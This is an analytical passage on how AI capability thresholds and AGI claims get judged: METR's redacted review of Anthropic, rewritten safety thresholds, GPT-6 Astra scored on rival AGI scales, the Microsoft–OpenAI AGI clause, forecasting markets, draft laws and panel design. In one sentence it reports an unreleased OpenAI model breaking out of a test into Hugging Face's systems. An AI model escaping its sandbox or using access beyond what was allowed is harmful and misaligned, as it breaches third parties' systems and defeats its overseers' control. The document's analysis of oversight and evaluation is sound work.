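| Access | The model, a version without guardrails, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Internal data, interviews and a private risk report, but not unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models |
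| What the company could do | Review and approve the post; legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Decline requests; redact any non-public information |
| What METR could publish regardless | Parts that depended only on public information | Its highest-level conclusions about risk, and whether they depended on redacted material |
| What happened | METR did not change its conclusions or tone | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

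METR supports this kind of arrangement as a prototype, but warned in June that readers should not treat it as robust formal oversight. The November terms were better in one important respect, because METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended on evidence they couldn't see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says the redactions remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold details of training methods, but it would apply most strongly to the evidence that best explains a speed-up.

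Readers mostly have to take the verdict on trust. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it did receive free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

### Whether companies should judge themselves

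The main argument for letting companies judge is that they have the best evidence. For most dangers, Google DeepMind argues, an attacker may try harder than the company's testers to get a model to misbehave, but nobody outside is likely to try harder than Google to use its models for AI research. Google's own progress in AI research is therefore unusually good evidence about this threshold.

Companies can also decide quickly. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra within a day of reaching it. By contrast, METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out in November, almost four months later, when Anthropic already had newer models.

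The argument against letting a company decide is that it has reasons to avoid concluding that its model has crossed the threshold, since that would bring slower development, expensive security and awkward questions from investors. Anthropic's policy adds another consequence by requiring outside review when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold and the public version is heavily redacted. If Anthropic concludes that the model falls short, this requirement doesn't apply, however many redactions it makes. METR reviewed the February and August reports anyway, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, can request a review. Neither safeguard makes review automatic in close cases, where it would be most useful.

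Loose wording gives the company more room to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. After one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that this appeared to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. But that level may require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Outsiders couldn't tell from the published definition which reading was correct.

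Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Its framework sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical ones, but lets the company move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

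### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

Companies have also rewritten the policies they judge themselves by.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating the ability to survive and copy itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and drops prespecified tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI splits its "Model Autonomy" category in three, and only self-improvement keeps High and Critical levels |
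| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its earlier system of required safeguards with company plans and separate recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | Anthropic revises how it would decide whether a model has crossed the automated R&D threshold |
| July 2026 | Anthropic revises the same threshold again |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces that it is rewriting its framework |

The February change mattered most. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company now argues that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. *Responsible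 Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, argues that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise them, particularly if other developers made no similar promises. Having reserved that right is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a commitment, but it also means that outsiders should have relied on the original promise less than many did.

The July revision came a week before 15 July, the date of the models in METR's review. In it, Anthropic decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. For example, suppose models used to gain ten points a year on some index, and would now gain five without AI but ten with it. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before.

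The reason is sound, and the revision doesn't invalidate METR's finding that progress is speeding up compared with the past. Still, the change made the threshold harder to cross shortly before Anthropic decided whether it had been crossed. The March 2025 version of the policy also had a lower level for models that could do entry-level research work. The current table has no equivalent, although Anthropic suggests that adding an earlier threshold may be sensible.

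OpenAI explained its August rewrite by saying that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted its systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to the breach and to the discovery that Astra might be at the Critical level. New monitoring, which uses about 20% more computing power, became compulsory for training OpenAI's most capable models, so a rewrite can add burdens for the company as well as remove them.

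Some rewording is unavoidable, since the flaws in a definition often become clear only when a model comes close to meeting it. Anthropic publishes a list of its changes, which is how outsiders know about them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also credits the August report with revealing alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. A company could keep this flexibility and make its rulings easier to trust by committing in advance to what it will do when the evidence is mixed. After changing a threshold, it could also publish its next verdict under both the old wording and the new. Anthropic would then have ruled in its August report on the threshold as worded before 8 July as well as after.

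## Where one model lands on rival scales

By 1 September 2026, OpenAI had determined that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the same model might be AGI. The framework has a written threshold for the cybersecurity rating, but the AGI claim is based on remarks to reporters, so anyone checking it has to choose a definition of AGI first.

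### What Brockman, Huang and OpenAI said

Brockman's remarks at the launch briefing varied in strength. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called it "not unreasonable" to feel that we are now in the AGI era, and reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. He was clearest in a remark quoted in Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026): "For me personally, I do think we're there."

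Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that "we're into the AGI era now", but that the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. On that view, the era can begin before most people would call any model AGI. His closing line at the briefing, "Welcome to the AGI era", is therefore a weaker claim than "Astra is AGI".

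News reports differ on whether OpenAI itself declared AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Brockman told journalists Astra qualifies as AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the claim to the company. Android Authority says Brockman stopped short of declaring AGI on OpenAI's behalf.

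The evidence favours Android Authority's account. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch page uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. The formal level claim the company made that week was the much narrower one about an automated research intern.

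Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang offered no test results that would let readers judge his claim apart from his financial interest in it, though that interest doesn't make the claim false.

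It was also the second time that year that Huang had announced AGI's arrival. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, TechSpot (2026) reports. If he was right then, AGI had already arrived before his announcement about Astra.

Neither man gave a criterion. The Next Web says Brockman was using the charter's definition, which it gives as systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI has used that phrase elsewhere, but the charter refers to economically valuable work. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Huang and Nvidia have previously defined AGI as a system that earns top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests in many fields. An assessor could test a model against that definition, but OpenAI's launch tables include no professional certification exams.

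### One model on six scales

In the table, a "published" verdict is one that someone else has announced, and an "inferred" verdict comes from comparing the scale's wording with the evidence.

| Scale | Evidence | Verdict it supports | Missing piece | Source of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's matrix, general column | Very high scores in mathematics and puzzle games; GPT-5.5's results against professionals | Level 1 (Emerging) is secure and Level 2 (Competent) is plausible | Comparison with skilled adults on a representative list of cognitive tasks | Inferred |
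| OpenAI's five stages | New results on prime numbers; use of ordinary software | Stage 4 (Innovators) on the short definitions, stage 2 (Reasoners) on the stricter ones | A record of several days' work on a user's behalf | Inferred |
| OpenAI's charter | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam | Not shown to be AGI | A GDPval score, human baselines and physical work | Published |
| Duration level | A press report that recent models, including Astra, can finish week-long tasks | Week-level in software, provisionally | Astra's success rate, its interval and results in other fields | Inferred from a published report |
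| Cognitive battery (*A Definition of AGI*) | Large gains in reasoning, long-text recall and vision | Above GPT-5's 57%, probably below 100% | Grades for all ten abilities, especially long-term memory | Inferred |
| User roles (Feng and colleagues) | How the model behaves in Codex | Level 4 (approver) in that product; none for the model alone | Each deployment's permissions and usage logs | Inferred |

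DeepMind's matrix rates AI by human percentiles, but OpenAI's launch tables provide little evidence about these because they mostly compare Astra with other models. If Astra is at least as good as GPT-5.5 was on GDPval, it is probably Competent at self-contained office work. But GPT-5.5 failed nearly all of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and DeepMind's definition doesn't specify how much each kind of work should count.

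ARC Prize found that in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who completed the level. This supports at least a Level 2 rating in DeepMind's narrow column, for learning unfamiliar puzzle games. Because these games are only one kind of task, the result adds little to the case for Level 2 in the general column.

**OpenAI's stages.** Astra easily fits the short definitions of stages 2 to 4. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and it operates ordinary software. At launch, OpenAI also published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. The stricter definitions require an Agent to act for a user for several days and an Innovator to come up with innovations itself. The prime-number work may meet the Innovator standard, depending on how much of it Astra did alone.

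The launch page has no comparable evidence for the Agent stage. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, tasks took Astra about 40 minutes each. The report of week-long tasks doesn't provide that evidence either, because it counts the hours a person would need. Astra may therefore have reached stage 4 without evidence that it reached stage 3.

Within days of Brockman's and Huang's remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said an internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. This is not evidence that Astra could have found the proof itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the internal model was more capable than Astra, and that abilities spread across several systems do not all belong to one of them.

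**The charter.** Tech Trenches, a newsletter, argues that the launch did not establish that Astra meets the charter's definition. It points out that both the launch announcement and the system card omitted GDPval. The omission is not evidence that Astra would have scored badly, but the work scores OpenAI did publish don't show whether Astra meets the definition either. Astra's AutomationBench score is more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%, but there is no human baseline to show whether Astra outperforms people.

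Astra's launch results suggest large gains on three of the ten abilities in the cognitive battery from *A Definition of AGI*: on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing. If Astra earned full marks for all three and matched GPT-5 on the other seven, its total would be 72%. It may have improved on some of the other seven too, so this is only a rough estimate.

Astra is harder to grade on long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. In Codex, an experimental feature lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of its work after they no longer fit in its context window, the text it can process at once. A grader who counted this as memory storage could add up to ten points, for a total of 82%. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably object, since they regard supplying a model with stored text as a workaround.

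**User roles.** OpenAI's page says that in Codex, Astra can ask a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on reasonable assumptions but waits for input on decisions with major consequences. This is close to Feng and colleagues' Level 4, though the same model could be at another level in a different product.

Forrester, a research firm, places current AI at the first of its own four stages, which are competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent AGI. On this scale, a competent system acts effectively within one domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over days, and detects gaps in its own knowledge but does not reliably fill them. DeepMind's "Competent" level covers far more than one domain, so a model could easily be Competent on Forrester's scale and only Emerging on DeepMind's.

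### Tests that Astra never took

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published its comparison on 10 September. It sets Astra against the tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed over more than 70 years. They include:

- Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to hold a conversation like a person
- the Lovelace Test, which asks for a creation that the system's designers cannot account for
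- the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen
- Nilsson's employment test
- benchmarks for video games, robotics, scientific discovery and driving

The AGI Society found that Astra's results cover several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison lists only evidence from earlier GPT models.

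Evidence from an older model is more useful for some tests than others. If a weaker GPT model could pass as a person in conversation, Astra probably could too, unless its training had made it sound less human. But one model's result on the Lovelace Test is little evidence about the next model, because the test depends on whether designers can explain a particular creation.

The missing tests also matter more for some definitions than others. A language model without a robot body cannot make coffee. That would count against it under Nilsson's test but not on DeepMind's scale, which excludes physical tasks. According to VentureBeat, DeepMind's team also thought that failing the coffee test may show that a system is not AGI, but that passing it proves little.

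According to the comparison, there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Running every test on the list would not provide one, because the list has no rule for how many a system must pass. One entry has its own threshold. It is a set of ten tasks from Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat eight successes as strong evidence of generality.

### Verdicts since 2023

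Claims that AGI has arrived are older than Astra. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that language models already qualified as AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The same year, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 "Emerging AGI". According to VentureBeat, the DeepMind group considered the chatbots Competent at some narrow tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at mathematics and planning.

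These two verdicts are closer than they look. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, as DeepMind's grid does. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general but barely articulate, which corresponds to a low level in the grid's general column. Agüera y Arcas calls such a system AGI, while DeepMind's team calls it an early stage of AGI.

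| Date | Who | System | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Morris and colleagues | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 | Level 1, "Emerging AGI" |
| 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Language models | AGI |
| July 2024 | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's own AI | Stage 1, close to stage 2 |
| February 2026 | Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, in *Nature* | Current AI | Human-level general intelligence |
| Earlier in 2026 | Huang | Agents such as OpenClaw | AGI |
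| 3 September 2026 | Brockman, personally | Astra | "We're there" |
| 4 September 2026 | Bauschard | Astra | "Proto-AGI" |
| 6 September 2026 | Huang | Astra | AGI |

The "Proto-AGI" verdict comes from *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), a newsletter essay on education. The label fits the evidence reasonably well, but it isn't a level on any published scale, so no result could show it was wrong.

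If AGI did arrive in 2026, it is also unclear why Astra should mark its arrival. OpenAI's launch tables include the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an independent tester. Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below three Claude models, the best of which scored 65.7. Those three would also have passed any threshold on the index that Astra passed. The case for Astra therefore has to rest on abilities where it was clearly ahead, such as operating a computer or learning unfamiliar games.

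### Disagreements about facts

Some of the disagreement is about what Astra can do, and further testing could settle it. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales AI Institute, is confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Testers could check this by giving Astra and a group of children the same tasks.

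Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who promoted the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The prime-number results are some evidence against his view, at least in mathematics. A stronger test would be whether Astra or people chose the problems and had the main ideas.

Tests have already settled one such question. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI might solve the games but would need to explore far more than people do. Astra solved them, using fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize has accepted that its expectation was wrong.

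The two sides also agree more about the facts than the headlines suggest. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, posted soon after the launch that multiple reports suggested Astra was "a genuine advance" (quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*). ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI but still described it as a step change in capability.

### Disagreements about definitions

Other disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on what Astra can do, and a higher benchmark score would not settle them. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple query. Agüera y Arcas knows how much text language models train on, but he defines generality by the range of things a model can do after training.

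Bauschard sorts definitions of AGI into six kinds: a human-level generalist, an efficient learner, an economic worker, an autonomous agent, an inventor, and the beginning of an era. Brockman's remarks fit the last best. Bauschard notes that this kind of claim is harder to disprove than the others, since people can only judge in hindsight when an era began.

The *Nature* comment drew a similar dispute. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every task, since no person has either. The philosopher Edward Feser has written an essay against academics who claim that AI has human-level intelligence. According to *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, his complaint is that they define intelligence too loosely. More test results would not answer that complaint, because it is about what the tests are supposed to measure.

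Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, rejects the claim about Astra for a different reason. She told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge it against. She also criticises both of OpenAI's definitions, because what counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. Her argument applies equally to a confident claim that Astra is not AGI.

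### Disagreements about thresholds

People who share a definition can also disagree about how much of it a system must satisfy. Walsh doubts that Astra has matched "all human cognitive capabilities", but DeepMind's definition and the charter require only "most". Chen and colleagues' point that humans are imperfect is a good argument against requiring "all", because no person would pass. But it doesn't show how far below "all" the threshold should be, and a jagged system may fail at things that nearly every person can do.

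Suppose Walsh is right and testers find 20 simple tasks that eight-year-olds can do and Astra can't. Astra is then not AGI under a standard of "all". Those 20 failures would hardly affect the result under a rule that requires passing more than half of a list of 5,000 tasks. If the rule also set a minimum in every domain, the result would depend on whether the failures were spread across domains or concentrated in one, such as remembering what someone said the day before.

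## Who gets to declare that a level has been reached

When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, nobody had to accept their definition, and no money changed hands. A year earlier, a declaration could have had legal consequences, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI, and a ruling that OpenAI had built it would have ended some of Microsoft's rights.

### The AGI clause

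OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Brockman, who wrote the announcement, described AGI as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one person.

The contract used another definition. The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost the same wording as OpenAI's charter. A system could meet that definition without meeting Brockman's, because most paid work doesn't require a world expert.

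The original terms also let OpenAI's board, an interested party, make the decision. Its declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from the lawsuit.

A later agreement, from 2023, made AGI harder to declare. Willison quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this condition was added to the requirement to outperform people, and that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

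Applying this test takes a forecast as well as accounting, because of the word "ability". A model that could plausibly earn $10 billion a year would earn $100 billion in ten years if no rival undercut it, but the reported wording leaves unclear whether that counts as having the ability now. The condition did protect Microsoft, which would lose access only once OpenAI's systems were valuable enough to pay early investors in full.

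In 2025, Microsoft was able to renegotiate because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it had supplied 85% of the limited partners' money, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year.

The new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced that October, kept OpenAI's right to declare AGI but required an "independent expert panel" to verify the declaration. It also made less depend on the verdict. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that no longer mentioned AGI.

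| At stake | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Runs through 2032, including models built after AGI | Runs through 2032, but is no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Ends when the panel verifies AGI or after 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
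| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other clouds | Microsoft's Azure keeps exclusive rights until AGI | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |

Under the October terms, OpenAI would have gained in several ways if the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would have gained if it did not. A great deal of money therefore depended on the panel's membership and rules. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not disclose who would serve, what criteria the panel would use or how they defined AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* adds that nobody knew who would choose the members. It still calls AGI a "formal, technical milestone" under the deal, which is hard to accept when the criteria were secret.

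The October announcement also has no deadline for a ruling, no appeals procedure, and no rule on whether OpenAI could try again after a rejection. On the published terms, Microsoft had no way to call the panel, so OpenAI alone decided when to raise the question and could have waited for its strongest evidence.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement published the same day (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining it, "remains the same". The statement confirmed to investors that the trigger still existed without specifying what would set it off. Two months later, the companies made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

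### Why the companies may have preferred dates and caps

A verdict creates a lot of uncertainty if large payments depend on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion a year from the start of 2026, and that payments would stop when a panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030. The total would be $10 billion if the panel said "yes" at the end of 2026, and $50 billion if it never did. With $40 billion at stake, either company could justify spending large sums on lawyers to influence the ruling. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, a newsletter item from the week of the April deal, says the panel had seemed "like a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

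If both companies thought there was an even chance of a "yes" at the end of 2026 and little chance of one at any other time, they would both expect payments to average $30 billion. A fixed total of $30 billion would suit them just as well and save the cost of the dispute. Microsoft gives a similar reason in its announcement, saying that the new terms offer "greater predictability".

But the companies will find it harder to agree on a fixed sum when they disagree about AI progress. If OpenAI put the chance of a "yes" at 70% and Microsoft put it at 30%, OpenAI would expect to pay $22 billion and Microsoft would expect to receive $38 billion. No single figure would satisfy both unless one side got something else in return. In April, OpenAI got the right to sell all its products through rival clouds. Sources wrote that this right was "clearly worth more than whatever AGI meant", because it gave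 OpenAI access to more computing power.

Both chief executives had spoken dismissively of the term AGI before they signed the October agreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* quotes Altman calling it "not a super useful term" and Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissing self-awarded AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had also written in March 2025 that it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, a gradual process that doesn't fit well with a contract that needs a single date.

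If the October terms had still applied in September, a formal AGI declaration about GPT-6 Astra would have started a process that could end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Under the April terms, Brockman could offer a personal opinion without any contractual effect.

### Forecasters, bettors and prize organisers

Forecasting websites also have to decide whether AGI has been reached so they can score forecasts about it. They usually publish their criteria before anyone makes a prediction, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft never published any for their panel.

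Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has separate questions on when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will arrive. In July 2026, its users forecast September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. Either system could reasonably be called AGI, so the forecast date for AGI differs by more than three years depending on the definition.

The stricter question, copied on the prediction market Manifold as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a "single unified software system" to meet several criteria. One is to reliably pass a two-hour conversation test in which the judges ask difficult questions and can exchange text, images and audio. Because one system must meet all the criteria, no one could combine Astra's results with those of the stronger internal model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

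The title of the Metaculus question also requires that the system be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". If nobody runs the conversation test, the question could stay open for years after a system became able to pass. The AGI Society found no results for Astra even on Turing's less demanding test. An open question on Metaculus is therefore weak evidence that no system qualifies.

A question about one benchmark score is much easier to settle. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) asked about François Chollet's ARC puzzles. The few people who made forecasts expected the answer to be 2026, but Metaculus resolved it as 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's result. The same result did not win ARC Prize's grand prize, which also required open-source code. Both rulings were correct, because the question asked whether any AI had reached the score, while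 the prize was meant to reward a method other researchers could use.

ARC Prize rules only on its own contest, and its refusal to call Astra AGI makes those narrower verdicts easier to trust.

Vague criteria are a bigger problem when the person meant to judge them leaves. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* was one of many Manifold markets in which the user RemNi asked whether AGI would arrive before some other event, such as fusion power. RemNi then deleted the account, so a moderator had to choose between two definitions of AGI for the whole set, one based on an "Extreme Turing Test" and the other on an AI that could replace a remote worker.

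The moderator disclosed a large bet against AGI arriving in the next few years. They thought the remote-worker definition would be harder to satisfy, which would help their bet, so they felt drawn to the other definition to avoid accusations of bias. Disclosure lets other users discount a judge's reasoning, but it doesn't make the judge neutral, and a judge who overcorrects can be just as wrong.

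The Marcus-Brundage bet is meant to leave less room for argument. It lists ten tasks for AI to do by the end of 2027 and sets the threshold at eight successes. A program can judge one of them, converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Two others, writing a book of Pulitzer quality and making a discovery of Nobel quality, need human judges, who may well disagree.

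Because the threshold is eight of the ten tasks, one disputed task often makes no difference. A system that clearly did nine would pass however the tenth was judged. If it clearly did six and failed one, with three in dispute, it would pass only if at least two of those three were judged successes.

Marcus cited these criteria in September when he responded to Huang. His objection was stronger because he had published them in advance, so nobody could accuse him of inventing a harder test after seeing Astra's results. The list also constrains Marcus, because if a system does eight of the tasks, he will find it hard to argue that they were never good evidence.

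The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence* would resolve as "yes" if an official government source announced by 31 July 2026 that AGI had been achieved in that country. Nobody would have to judge the AI itself, so a false declaration would count and an AGI that no government mentioned would not. Such questions are easy to resolve, but they measure what officials are willing to say.

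### When a law depends on the definition

Unlike a contract, which binds only the companies that sign it, a law can bind every developer, including those that think its definition of advanced AI makes no sense.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the ban would cover systems people already use.

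Any law that lists precursor traits risks covering ordinary systems. Legislators want to stop a dangerous system before anyone finishes it, so they have to list traits that appear before the danger does. Suppose a law banned any system "able to improve other AI systems". Ordinary coding agents would qualify, because AI companies use them to write training code. Adding "without human direction" would exclude many of them, but a regulator would then have to measure autonomy, and a developer could try to avoid the ban by adding an approval step that users click through without reading. A numerical threshold would be clearer, though companies' own safety policies show how hard it is to choose one and measure progress against it.

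Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Its trigger would be easier to explain, but someone would still have to decide how much of the building AI must do for the ban to apply.

Three other proposals depend less on a single declaration. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. As of 4 December 2026, neither the ban nor any of these proposals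 was law.

Under a ban, the government would normally have to show that a system has a forbidden trait, so an inconclusive test helps the developer. An approval rule makes the developer wait until the regulator is satisfied, so the same test result delays the developer instead. Lawmakers still have to define which models are "advanced" enough to need approval, but an error there is less serious because it leads to an unnecessary review rather than an unnecessary ban.

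### How to design a panel

Suppose the October 2025 terms had still applied in September 2026, and OpenAI had formally declared that Astra was AGI. The panel would first have needed members both companies trusted. In commercial disputes, each side often chooses an equal number of members, who then choose a chair. If the members each sided with the company that appointed them, the chair would decide the case alone, so the choice of chair would matter more than the number of experts.

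Panel members might also hold shares in either company or hope to work for one later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a November 2026 announcement about outside safety researchers working inside the company, includes protocols for conflict disclosures, "cool off periods" and dispute resolution. An AGI panel would need at least these protocols, because a single verdict could be worth billions to one side.

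The panel would then need access to the model so that it could run its own tasks on the version and scaffold that OpenAI had named in its declaration. OpenAI's published results are not enough to determine whether Astra meets the charter's definition, so a panel that could only read them would have had to reject the claim or guess.

Companies can give outside evaluators less access than they promised. Altman said that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot "appears much more restrictive", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research, which is taking part, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. A contract can address restricted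 access by listing the required access in advance and treating a refusal to grant it as a failure to prove the claim.

Assessors also need time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Six weeks may be enough to examine existing tests, but is very short for creating new human baselines. A panel would need about 33 experts working full time for all six weeks to complete the 8,000 hours in the earlier example of week-long tasks.

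Apollo proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific claims that a developer makes. This would suit an AGI panel well, because OpenAI would have to commit to a written claim before the tests began. The 2019 definition would not be specific enough, so both companies would have to agree on a full criterion beforehand. Otherwise, the panel would be choosing the definition and the winner at the same time.

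The burden of proof depends partly on the panel's voting rule. Suppose five members each have an independent 20% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion.

| Votes needed for "yes" | Chance of approving a system that falls short | Chance of rejecting a system that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 6% | 6% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

A simple majority rule gives equal weight to a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no". Requiring four votes to declare that a level has been reached might suit a contract in which a wrong "yes" permanently ends one side's rights. For a safety rule, the panel should assume that a model has crossed the threshold unless four members agree that it hasn't.

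The figures also assume that members make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same leaked benchmark, they will probably all be wrong, and a larger panel won't help. It would be better for members to examine different kinds of evidence, such as new tests, expert reviews of finished work and records of real use.

If an AGI panel published its reasons, outsiders could look for such shared mistakes. Before it had any findings, Transluce announced what it planned to assess, what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under. An AGI panel could do the same, then publish its vote, its reasons and any dissent. Some evidence would have to stay confidential, as in METR's reviews of company safety rulings, but the panel could still say whether its verdict depended on that evidence.

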